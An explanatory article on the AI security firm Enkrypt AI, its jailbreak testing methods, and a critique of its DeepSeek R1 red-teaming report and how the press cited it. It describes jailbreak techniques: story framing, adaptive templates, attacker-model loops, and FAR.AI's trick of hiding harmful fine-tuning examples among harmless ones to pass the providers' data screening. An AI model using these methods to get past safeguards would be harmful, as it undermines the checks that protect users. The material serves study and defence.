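# Enkrypt AI and its red-teaming reports on open models

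## Enkrypt AI from its founding in 2022 to its sale in 2026

Enkrypt AI is a Boston company that sells security tests and safeguards for artificial intelligence, mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sahil Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi, who both hold PhDs from Yale, founded it in 2022. Anaconda, which distributes open-source software for the programming language Python, bought it in August 2026. The company became widely known through a January 2025 report in which it rated the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output.

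### Red teaming, jailbreaks and guardrails

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. These refusals are a learned tendency, and users can often get around them by rewording the request, for example by setting it inside a short story or spreading it over several innocent-looking questions. Wording that gets around a refusal is called a jailbreak. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and with language models much of the work is trying out jailbreaks. People can do this by hand, but a firm that wants to test many models usually has another language model write the attacks.

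The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produced the unwanted behaviour. A person, a simple program or a language model judges which attacks worked, and a lenient judge and a strict one can reach different rates from the same answers. An attacker who keeps trying will also get a higher rate than one who stops after a single try. Testers also publish ratios, such as "11 times more likely", which depend as much on the comparison model's rate as on the tested model's.

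A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks what users send in and what the model sends back, and blocks some of both without changing the model. Much of Enkrypt AI's market is businesses that use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These businesses need guardrails most because the developer of an open-weight model cannot force a filter on the people who run it, and a later user can train the refusals away, sometimes by accident.

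### The first product and the first figure

Enkrypt AI (2024) announced a $2.35 million seed round on February 27, 2024. The venture firm Boldcap led the round, and Berkeley SkyDeck, Kubera VC, Arka VC, Veredas Partners, Builders Fund and individual investors joined. Agarwal was chief executive and Harshangi chief technology officer. Their team had previously built AI models for the US Department of Defense and for businesses in self-driving cars, music, insurance and financial technology. The technology news site VentureBeat, which puts the founding in 2023, reported that the company had no revenue and was still developing its product with early partners.

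That product was Sentry, a gateway that messages from a company's employees and customers pass through on their way to a language model. Sentry checks whether the sender may use that model, removes or anonymises personal data, and looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the input to hijack an application. It also filters toxic or off-topic content. Security managers get a dashboard of all the company's language-model projects.

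The only evidence for Sentry at the time was a result from one Fortune 500 company that used Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. VentureBeat reported that jailbreaks there had worked 6% of the time and that Sentry had cut this to 0.6%. Neither the article nor Enkrypt AI's release describes the attacks or gives their number. Shibu's *Two Yale PhDs Are Trying to Make AI Hallucinate 10x Less*, in *Entrepreneur*, then presented the figures as hallucination rates, stating that AI models usually hallucinate at a rate of 6% and that the founders could bring this down to 0.6%. A hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact, is a different fault from a jailbreak, and the release gives no rate for it.

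### How the products fit together

Enkrypt AI begins a sale with red teaming, running automated attacks against the customer's model to find which kinds of request it fails on. Its guardrails then block those kinds of attack in daily use. Its compliance tools turn rules such as the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, into controls that the software enforces, and give the customer something to show auditors.

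The company also offers to fix the model itself if the customer can retrain it. For a version of AI21's Jamba 1.5 model, Enkrypt AI generated training examples that targeted the weaknesses its tests had found. It then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one.

Enkrypt AI's *Turn pre-release red teaming into a release gate and a training signal* sets out the terms for laboratories that build models. The tests run on infrastructure that the client controls and lead to a decision to release the model or hold it back. Enkrypt AI discloses nothing publicly without the client's explicit agreement, so outsiders see little of the paid work. They mainly see what the company tests and publishes on its own initiative. Since May 2024, its most regular publication of this kind has been its safety leaderboard.

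Jacob (2024), in *Enkrypt AI Unveils LLM Safety Leaderboard*, presented the ranking as part of the Sentry suite. The leaderboard covered 36 models at first, according to MediaPost's *No, You're Not Hallucinating, But Now There's A Leaderboard For That*, and later grew to 13 pages of models. Enkrypt AI said that an early version of the risk score was an average over four categories: jailbreaks, bias, malware and toxicity. The later score in Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* averages the attack success rates of five tests, for bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) dangers. The DeepSeek report used the same five tests.

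Enkrypt AI converts this average into a rating from 5 (safe) to 0 (risky). A risk score of 0 corresponds to a rating of 5, a score of 25 to a 3 and a score of 62.5 to a 0, so the rating is 5 minus 0.08 times the risk score. The average can hide large differences between tests. If the five tests carry equal weight, a model that fails half of the CBRN attacks and none of the others has a risk score of 10 and a rating of 4.2. A model that fails a tenth of the attacks in every test gets the same rating, but a buyer worried about weapons is unlikely to consider the two models equally safe.

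The leaderboard and the company's reports on single models are free. After the DeepSeek report, Enkrypt AI released a retrained, safer version of R1, recommended pairing it with guardrails that it said could detect and block 99% of attacks, and invited other model makers to get in touch. The free reports thus advertise the company's red teaming and create demand for its remedies. This conflict of interest is common to vendor assessments, which are model tests published by companies that sell AI security products.

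### The papers of 2024

Enkrypt AI's researchers wrote three papers in 2024 that describe its methods in more detail than its marketing does. In the first, *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's refusals change when users modify the model. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and ran each configuration three times. In the automated attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a jailbreak, the target model answered, and GPT-4o judged whether the attack had worked. If it had failed, GPT-4o tried new wordings until one succeeded or it reached a fixed limit.

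Fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose, mostly made models easier to break. Attacks succeeded 64% of the time against the original Llama-3.1-8B and every time against two fine-tuned versions of it. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to write database queries raised the success rate only from 62% to 68%. The rate for Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B was already 100% before fine-tuning, so it could not rise.

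Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, had less regular effects on the attack success rate:

| Model | Original | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 86% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 96% | 50% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

Quantization to 2 bits clearly made the models less resistant to attacks. Kumar and colleagues also concluded that moderate quantization, to 4 or 8 bits, made models more resistant than the originals. This fits the two newer models but not Llama-2-7B, whose rate of successful attacks rose. The test used 50 requests, so each one changes the rate by two percentage points.

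In its first public figure, from February 2024, the company reported that jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-2-7B 6% of the time. The paper reports 48%. The most likely explanation is that the paper's attack is stronger, since it rewrites failed attempts and tries again, but without a description of the earlier test, nobody outside the company can be sure.

The researchers then switched on Enkrypt AI's guardrails, and the attack success rate fell to 0% for all 26 models. The filter on incoming messages caught about 67% of the harmful queries, and the filter on outgoing answers dealt with the rest. This is a strong result on these 50 requests, but a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 0%, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests these filters would block.

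The second paper, *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), describes a pipeline in which language models generate harmful prompts on a wide range of topics, for use in red teaming or retraining. It produced 51,000 prompts, and the researchers tried 3,000 of them on each of 10 models. They defined attack success rate in an unusual way, giving a model 100% once at least one attack had worked in every category of harm. A model could therefore refuse the great majority of the 3,000 prompts and still get the worst possible score. Kumar and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on red teaming, and the pipeline later supplied the training data for the Jamba project.

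In the third, *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave more than 50 models two tests that other researchers had adapted from psychology. In one, the model divides words between two names, for instance seven words about careers and seven about home life between Ben and Anna. In the other, it writes short profiles of two characters and then matches them to roles, such as engineer or housekeeper. GPT-4o labelled the decisions.

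Each word test is scored plus one, minus one or zero, depending on which way the model leaned, and the overall score is the average across all tests. This score does not reflect how strongly the model leaned. A model that gives Ben four career words and three home words, and Anna the reverse, scores the same as a model that gives Ben every career word and Anna every home word. A score near 100% therefore means that a model leaned the same way in almost every test, perhaps only slightly.

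The average scores ranged from 6.17% for Google's Gemma-2-27b to 98.62% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Kumar and colleagues concluded that newer or larger models are not automatically less biased. Their results support this, since Meta's small chat model rose from 39.67% in the Llama 2 generation to 72.86% in Llama 3. But their table contradicts their stronger claim that newer models show more bias. Google's small Gemma model fell from 76.03% to 35.86% between generations, and every later OpenAI model in the study scored below GPT-3.5-turbo.

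Neither the bias paper nor the jailbreak paper gives confidence intervals, which would show how much the percentages might change if someone repeated the tests. Enkrypt AI has since criticised a rival's leaderboard for the same omission, saying that small differences in rank may be noise.

### From chatbots to agents

In 2025 the company shifted its focus from models that answer questions to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Many agents reach that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted by spring 2025, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through this protocol. One server might let an agent read a database, another might let it send email, and a flaw in either gives an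 attacker a way in.

In October 2025 the company launched a scanner for MCP servers and published the results of its first survey, *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025). In the survey, 32% of servers had at least one critical vulnerability, and servers averaged 5.2 vulnerabilities of any severity. The most common problem, found in 41% of servers, was missing authorization checks. The scanner found 26 vulnerabilities in one popular server, which lets agents manage clusters of computers. Thirteen of them let an attacker make the server run commands added to an ordinary request.

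In a commercial pattern similar to that of its model reports, Enkrypt AI offered a free assessment of any MCP server and paid plans for teams with many of them. The scanner inspects a server's code, settings, tools and network connections before anyone uses it. A gateway, roughly the agent equivalent of Sentry for chatbots, then blocks suspicious calls between agent and server as they happen. The company also planned a registry where buyers could look up a server's security score before installing it. It later added red teaming for agents and a tool for limiting what agents may do.

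In a much larger scan over two months in the summer of 2026, Enkrypt AI examined 25,000 MCP servers with more than 268,000 tools and found over 143,000 vulnerabilities, which affected 73% of the servers (Anaconda, 2026). This percentage isn't directly comparable to the 32% from 2025, which counts only servers with a critical flaw. The average of about 5.7 vulnerabilities per server is close to the earlier 5.2.

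It is unknown how many of the 143,000 an attacker could exploit. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, surveyed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro and judged that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI had identified were exploitable. They used a different scanner, so their percentage does not apply to the 143,000, and Enkrypt AI had said in 2025 that its critical findings contained no false positives. But Anaconda did not publish a breakdown by severity or say how anyone had checked the findings, so the 73% is best taken as the share of servers on which the scanner flagged at least one problem.

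### The sale to Anaconda

Anaconda published these figures on August 4, 2026, in its announcement that it had bought Enkrypt AI. The announcement gave no price. Anaconda already sold businesses a vetted supply of open-source packages and models, and had recently bought Kilo Code, which makes tools for programming with AI agents. Enkrypt AI was to add security checks on the models, agents and MCP servers that customers run. The purchase also brought a partnership with OpenAI that lets companies using ChatGPT Enterprise connect Enkrypt AI's audit and compliance controls. Anaconda promised the same for Anthropic's customers.

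The trade publication SecurityInfoWatch reported the news with the same scan figures, attributing them to Enkrypt AI. Existing products, plans and customer support were to continue unchanged while the two companies worked towards a single platform, but Anaconda set no date for it.

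## The January 2025 report on DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on January 20, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. By the end of the month, the model had reportedly wiped over a trillion dollars from stock markets, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*.

Enkrypt AI (2025) announced its test results in a press release on January 31. The newswire copy links to a report file dated January 29, nine days after R1 came out. Automation made this speed possible. Enkrypt AI had said in *LLM Safety and Security* (2024) that testing a model took four hours, starting from more than 300 categories of attack.

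Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) compares R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It rates R1's risk as high in all five tests, although the attack success rates range from under 7% to 83%.

### The five tests

In the bias test, Enkrypt AI asked R1 to link qualities, emotions, professions or objects with groups that differ in religion, race, gender or health. The web version of the report, *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), gives an attack success rate of 83%, with notable failures on health, race and religion. R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, and three times as biased as Claude 3 Opus. Enkrypt AI warned that businesses using R1 might break US laws on lending, housing and health care, as well as the EU AI Act.

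The DeepSeek report does not specify which scoring method it used, so it is unclear what an unbiased model would score on this test. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used questions of the same form as the sample that Enkrypt AI published, in which the model matches two invented people from different groups to two jobs. It counted the share of decisions that disadvantaged the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Enkrypt AI's own 2024 bias paper used a different score, on which an unbiased model gets zero.

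If Enkrypt AI counted as Bai and colleagues did, R1's 83% is 33 points above neutral, and the 28% that the ratio implies for Claude 3 Opus is well below neutral. Refusals could explain the low figure. A model that refused 45% of the questions and split its other decisions evenly would score about 28% if refusals count as failed attacks. Bai and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused every decision question on some topics. But on the questions the models answered, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet made the most biased decisions of the eight models in their study. Claude 3 Opus's good result in the DeepSeek report may therefore be due to how Enkrypt AI treated refusals.

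The harmful-content test covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and crime. Enkrypt AI tried to jailbreak R1 either by setting the harmful request inside a story or by putting it into a standard template that changed step by step in response to the model's answers. Enkrypt AI reported that 45% of these attacks succeeded, and that R1 was weakest on criminal planning, guns, other illegal weapons and controlled substances. R1 was 11 times more vulnerable than o1, 6 times more than Claude 3 Opus and 2.5 times more than GPT-4o.

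For toxicity, the testers gave R1 unfinished text and checked whether its continuation contained threats, insults, profanity or sexually explicit material. The attacks succeeded 6.68% of the time, most often for profanity and what Enkrypt AI calls severe toxicity. R1 was 4.5 times more likely than GPT-4o to produce toxic text and 2.5 times more likely than o1, while Claude 3 Opus produced almost none. R1 ranked in the bottom fifth of the more than 100 models on the company's leaderboard, so most models must produce very little toxic text in this test. In the press release, Enkrypt AI described R1 as being in the bottom fifth "for AI safety", although the ranking in the report covers only toxicity.

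Enkrypt AI's "insecure code" test checked whether R1 would produce malware, although the term usually refers to code with accidental security holes. The company asked R1 for designs or components of malicious programs in a range of programming languages, and asked it to reproduce known malware signatures. The attacks succeeded 78% of the time. Enkrypt AI found R1 4.5 times more vulnerable than o1, 2.5 times more than Claude 3 Opus and 1.25 times more than GPT-4o. Six months later, in *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025), the company described its insecure-code test as a check for accidental flaws, such as passwords left in the code. Either the test had changed by then or one of the descriptions is wrong.

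In the CBRN test, 13% of attacks on R1 succeeded. R1 was 3.5 times more vulnerable than o1 and Claude 3 Opus, and twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o. The questions were about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so the 13% includes cybersecurity, which is unrelated to CBRN weapons, and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI defines the CBRN score on its leaderboard in the same way. However, the press release spelled out CBRN as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear when it gave the 3.5 ratio.

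Enkrypt AI may have taken its three fields from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers the same ones. The benchmark is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Enkrypt AI did not name a source for its own questions.

### The rates behind the ratios

The report's text gives the ratio of R1's attack success rate to each comparison model's rate, but not the comparison models' rates themselves. Dividing R1's rate by each ratio gives an approximate rate for that model. For harmful content, R1's rate was 45%, which gives about 4% for o1 (45% divided by 11) and 18% for GPT-4o (45% divided by 2.5). The table shows all the rates calculated this way, with Enkrypt AI's ratios in brackets.

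| Test | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | about 83% ("similar") | about 83% ("similar") | 28% (3×) |
| Harmful content | 45% | 18% (2.5×) | 4% (11×) | 7.5% (6×) |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 1.5% (4.5×) | 2.7% (2.5×) | almost 0% |
| Insecure code | 78% | 62% (1.25×) | 17% (4.5×) | 31% (2.5×) |
| CBRN | 13% | 6.5% (2×) | 3.7% (3.5×) | 3.7% (3.5×) |
| Average of the five | 45% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

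Only the R1 column contains reported rates. The others derive from rounded figures and could be off by a few points. For example, if Enkrypt AI rounded its ratios to the nearest half, the 2.5 for harmful content could be anything from 2.25 to 2.75, which would put GPT-4o's rate between 16% and 20%.

The company's leaderboard offers weak support for the 4% figure. Enkrypt AI gave o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, a rating of 4.8 out of 5 for harmful content, which corresponds to 4% if the scale is linear. But the same conversion gives 40% for o1-preview's toxicity rating of 3, far from the 2.7% that the report implies for o1. The scale may not be linear, or the two models may differ greatly.

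The report's summary gives four ratios, comparing R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, with GPT-4o on toxicity, and with o1 on insecure code and harmful output. For each, Enkrypt AI picked the model that gave the largest usable ratio. Claude 3 Opus's toxicity rate was too close to zero to give one. Compared with GPT-4o on all four measures, R1 was equally biased, 4.5 times as toxic, 1.25 times as likely to write malware and 2.5 times as likely to produce harmful content.

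The summary's most misleading line is that R1 is "3x more biased than claude-3-opus". Someone choosing between R1 and o1 would have to read further to learn that the two are about equally biased. Claude 3 Opus is also an unusually demanding standard, since Enkrypt AI has listed it on the leaderboard as the safest model.

Ratios can also make a small difference look large. R1 scored 4.5 times as high as GPT-4o in toxicity, a gap of about 5 percentage points. In insecure code it scored only 1.25 times as high, but the gap was about 16 points. The headline figure of 11 is so high largely because very few attacks on o1 succeeded. The leaderboard calculates overall risk as the average of all five tests, and by that measure R1 is about twice as risky as o1 and 1.3 times as risky as GPT-4o.

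R1 did not outperform any comparison model on any of the five tests, though how far it fell behind depended on the model it was compared with.

### What the report leaves out

Enkrypt AI did not state how many prompts it used, who or what judged the answers, what settings it ran the models with, or how it accessed R1. It also gave no margins of error.

The number of prompts matters most for the headline. If Enkrypt AI ran 100 harmful-content attacks on each model, and 45 succeeded against R1 and 4 against o1, R1 would be 11 times more vulnerable. With 3 successes against o1 the ratio would be 15, and with 5 it would be 9, so a different judgment on a single answer would change the headline. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 4 to about 30. With 1,000 prompts per model and the same success rates, it would run from about 8 to about 15. R1 is clearly worse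 than o1 in both cases, but 100 prompts would be too few to tell with confidence whether it is 5 times worse or 20.

The toxicity test must have used at least 374 prompts to produce a rate of 6.68%, if the figure is a simple share of prompts and not an average over categories. The other four rates are whole percentages, so the size of those tests can't be estimated in the same way.

The judge could matter just as much, as the malware test shows. Four of the seven categories in Enkrypt AI's 2024 malware tests have the same names as test modules in garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses. The malware prompt in the DeepSeek report also matches a garak template, so Enkrypt AI probably took at least some of its prompts from garak or from a common source.

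Garak's standard judge for these modules searches the answer for programming code and counts any code as a success. It doesn't check whether the code is harmful or would run, and garak's developers acknowledge tuning it to catch as much as possible at the expense of precision. Enkrypt AI may well have used a better judge, but if it used this one, the 78% is the share of requests to which R1 responded with any code.

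The other three categories in the 2024 list are EICAR, GTUBE and GTphish, which are harmless strings for testing antivirus, spam and phishing filters. They may be the "known malicious signatures" of the DeepSeek report, in which case some of the successful malware attacks produced no malware.

How Enkrypt AI accessed R1 matters because a host can add filters or standing instructions that change the answers. R1 is an open-weight model, so Enkrypt AI could have used DeepSeek's own service, another company's servers or a copy on its own machines. AppSOC, another security company that tested R1, warned that results might differ between versions and platforms. Settings matter too, since most models answer with some randomness and may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. For the harmful-content test, readers would also need to know how many times the testers could change the template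 before giving up, and whether each model got the same number of attempts.

### The published samples

The report prints one prompt and one answer for each test. Four of the five answers are much milder than the test names suggest.

The malware sample concerns a technique from DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, that keeps a program in memory after it has finished. Some viruses used it, but so did ordinary utilities. R1's answer is a harmless skeleton of a few lines that reserves memory and exits. garak's documentation describes requests of this type as not openly malicious, though useful for malware. The answer appears twice in the report, with the words "Here is the formatted version of your text" in between. This suggests that someone had a chatbot format the answer before publication, and that the sample is not R1's unedited output.

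In the CBRN sample, R1 explains how mustard gas damages DNA. Scientists have known this chemistry for decades, and some cancer drugs work in a similar way. The answer contains nothing on making, obtaining or spreading the gas. In the press release, Enkrypt AI called the answer "a clear biosecurity threat".

The harmful-content sample is an article on how terrorist groups recruit. Enkrypt AI presented it as the result of an advanced attack, but the printed prompt is a plain one-line request with no story or template. R1's article describes recruiters' methods from the outside, with the stated aim of helping to counter them. According to the press release, R1 had drafted "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations", but this misdescribes the printed text.

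In the toxicity sample, R1 continues a dialogue that opens with several swear words. It repeats the opening line and adds menacing lines in the style of a thriller. All the swear words in its answer come from the prompt, so a judge that checked the whole answer for profanity would count the testers' swearing as R1's.

The bias sample is stronger evidence. R1 had to invent profiles for two job applicants, one with an English-sounding name and one with a Spanish-sounding name, and then match them to a senior and a menial job. It gave the first applicant a business degree and the senior job, and the second a high-school diploma and the menial job. An unbiased model would produce this result half the time, so a single answer proves little, but it is an example of the fault the test is meant to find.

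The samples Enkrypt AI can publish may, however, be milder than the rest, because printing working malware or instructions for a weapon would spread them. *The WMDP Benchmark* dealt with the same problem by removing sensitive and export-controlled material and asking about knowledge that borders on the dangerous kind or forms part of it. The malware modules in garak also include open requests for ransomware and keyloggers, and Enkrypt AI may have used those as well.

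The mild samples show that Enkrypt AI counted some harmless or nearly harmless answers as successful attacks, though not that most of the successes were harmless. The report gives no way to estimate how many such answers it counted. The company could have sorted the successes by severity without publishing any dangerous text. In July 2025 Enkrypt AI itself criticised Microsoft's safety leaderboard for failing to separate mild violations from severe ones.

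The web version contains a plainer error. In a table based on a NIST list of AI risks, Enkrypt AI rated R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, though none of the five tests concerns energy use or pollution. The same table marks data privacy and confabulation (hallucination) as "Not Tested", although the description of the company's approach lists privacy breaches and hallucinations among the things it tests for.

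### The recommended remedies

Enkrypt AI considered R1 potentially suitable for narrow uses and did not advise businesses to avoid it, but strongly recommended safeguards for anyone who adopted it. It proposed retraining R1 on red-teaming data with direct preference optimisation, testing it continuously, and adding guardrails that adjust to the context. It also recommended that users log and monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and keep a "risk card" that informs executives about the model's safety.

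Enkrypt AI already sold much of what the report recommends. Jacob reported that its Sentry suite included red teaming and guardrails by May 2024, and the company also lists continuous monitoring among its tools. The advice is reasonable for an open-weight model that is vulnerable to many attacks, and other companies sell similar products. But the report includes no test of R1 with any of these safeguards, so buyers can't tell from it how much they would reduce the 45% or 78% figures.

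## How the DeepSeek report was cited and what other tests found

Enkrypt AI's best-known figure compares R1 only with o1, on one of five tests. By March 2025, a Washington think tank had used it to describe how often criminals exploit DeepSeek, something Enkrypt AI had not measured.

### How the "11 times" claim changed

Enkrypt AI (2025) stated in its January 31 press release that R1 was "11x more likely to generate harmful output compared to OpenAI's O1". The release's own headline, the line most people would read, left out o1 and called R1 "11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content".

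A few days later, TechRadar published *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. The figure came from a comparison with o1 alone, but the headline applied it to all other chatbots. In Enkrypt AI's report, R1 was only 2.5 times more vulnerable than GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 6 times more vulnerable than Claude 3 Opus.

The first sentence of TechRadar's article also changed the outcome being measured, describing R1 as "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". Enkrypt AI had counted how often R1 answered test prompts, not how often criminals used it. The mention of cybercriminals probably comes from the end of the release, where Sahil Agarwal warned that they could exploit R1's weaknesses. Further down, TechRadar also reported Enkrypt AI's ratio for hacking tools, which was 4.5.

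The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, then repeated TechRadar's wording exactly in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, by Matt Pearl and two colleagues. They introduced it with "Further research indicates". Their sentence mentions neither o1 nor Enkrypt AI, so a reader could not tell that the number came from a company that sells AI safeguards. They also cited the security company Check Point, which had found criminals using DeepSeek to write password-stealing malware. That finding is evidence of real exploitation, but it includes no rate for DeepSeek or any other model. The article ends by recommending that President Trump ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok.

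### The rest of the press coverage

Some outlets did little more than reprint the release. *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (The Manila Times, 2025) carried its text, and *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (Aimuengheuwa, 2025) used nearly the same words under a reporter's byline. IT-Online kept the list of ratios but wrote that the flaws were "what could be serious", while Enkrypt AI had called them serious.

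Computer Weekly was more careful, describing the results as "preliminary evidence" and noting that scientists had studied the reaction between mustard gas and DNA for years, though it still called R1's answer a potential biosecurity threat. It also reported that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had used jailbreaks to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail from DeepSeek. This confirms that other testers could jailbreak the model, but it doesn't show that the model was worse than its competitors.

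Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* drew on the full report as well as the release. It reported that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, a finding that Enkrypt AI had left out of the release. Capacity also ran its own small test and got pro-China answers about whether Taiwan is a country. Those answers show political bias, whereas Enkrypt AI tested for bias against social groups.

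BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* described one of the published samples more accurately than Enkrypt AI's own release did, calling it a post on terrorist recruitment tactics rather than a recruitment blog. BGR also pointed out that people who run R1 on their own machines would not receive any later safety fixes from DeepSeek. But it said readers did not need a jailbreak to make R1 misbehave, which later tests contradict. None of these three articles mentioned that Enkrypt AI sells the kind of safeguards it recommended.

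### Cisco's test and an inverted figure

Cisco, which sells an AI security product called AI Defense, published its own test of R1 on the same day as Enkrypt AI's release. Its researchers worked with the University of Pennsylvania and drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each one. Cisco measured the share of requests for which the program succeeded, using automatic checks and human review. It set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, which makes the test easier to repeat. The assessment cost less than $50.

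The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1. With o1-preview it succeeded on 26%, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025, *Fortune*). Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safety, but it did not test this explanation. Like Enkrypt AI, Cisco advised businesses to use third-party guardrails.

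CSIS also cited this test, writing that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent" of harmful prompts and that Google's Gemini blocked 64%. Both numbers are almost certainly attack success rates that CSIS mistook for block rates. Cisco gave most of its results only in a chart, but several readers agree on what it shows. SecurityWeek reported attack success rates of 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other models. If GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the prompts, its attack success rate would be 14%, well below that range. CX Today wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than GPT-4o and Meta's Llama, and a commenter under Cisco's post gave ChatGPT's rate as 86%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* also gives 86% as an attack success rate, but calls the model "GPT 1.5 Pro".

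The figure for Gemini fails a similar check. If Gemini blocked 64% of attacks, its attack success rate would be 36%, but Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives that rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Cisco's program jailbroke GPT-4o on 43 of the 50 requests and R1 on all 50. CSIS misreported this as GPT-4o blocking 43. The error makes a modest difference between the models look very large, in an article that argues for banning one of them.

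### How officials used the findings

The same inverted figures appear in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025), which gives jailbreak success rates of 14% for GPT-4o and 36% for Gemini. The council lists CSIS among its sources but cites two other pages for the GPT-4o figure, so the error may have begun elsewhere.

This assessment, from March 2025, also cites Enkrypt AI by name. Unlike TechRadar and CSIS, it keeps o1 as the comparison model for the ratio of 11, but it distorts other results. Enkrypt AI had reported that 45% of its harmful-content attacks succeeded and that R1 had written one recruitment blog. The council combined the two and wrote that R1 produced terrorist recruitment blogs "in 45% of tested scenarios". It also listed Claude 3 Opus as failing 0% of the harmful-content tests and 5% of the bias tests. Enkrypt AI's ratios imply about 7.5%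 and 28%, and it could not have calculated a ratio to a rate of 0%. The council's comparison table lists GPT-4o as blocking malware requests, but Enkrypt AI's ratio implies that it fulfilled about 62% of them.

The reference list makes the evidence look broader than it is. It includes Enkrypt AI's release, Computer Weekly's article about the release and a Euronews article twice each, under different numbers. In one place, for example, the claim about CBRN content has two reference numbers, one for the release and one for Computer Weekly's article about it.

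The council recommended that Tennessee continue to ban DeepSeek from government use. The state had blocked it on January 30, the day before Enkrypt AI's announcement, so the findings helped justify the ban but did not cause it.

Seven Republican senators made a similar claim in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 1, 2025, writing that R1 produced potentially harmful content at higher rates than American models (Office of Senator Young, 2025). Their source was a February article in the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporter had got R1 to write a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenage girls and to give instructions for a bioweapon attack. The senators did not mention Enkrypt AI.

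The Czech cyber security agency NÚKIB, in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), rates the threat from DeepSeek's app and online services as high because of Chinese law, the company's ties to the state and the data that the app sends to China. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open models if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. This rule protects against spying but does little about the weaknesses that Enkrypt AI tested, because a local copy of R1 is at least as easy to jailbreak as the hosted one.

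### Tests by researchers and the US government

Three days after Enkrypt AI's release, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which examined how easily an attacker can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The researchers used a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's output. They compared it with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune.

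The researchers trained each model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and added a jailbreak phrase to every prompt in training and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic screen customers' training data, so for their models the team hid 100 harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones. For Claude, each harmless prompt was the letter "a" repeated 546 times, and the answer was a polite request for clarification.

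Before this training, all four models refused almost every request in StrongREJECT, a test that scores how specific and convincing a model's harmful answers are. Gemini scored highest, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The American models therefore offered hardly more protection than R1 against an attacker willing to fine-tune them. Murphy and colleagues noted that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models.

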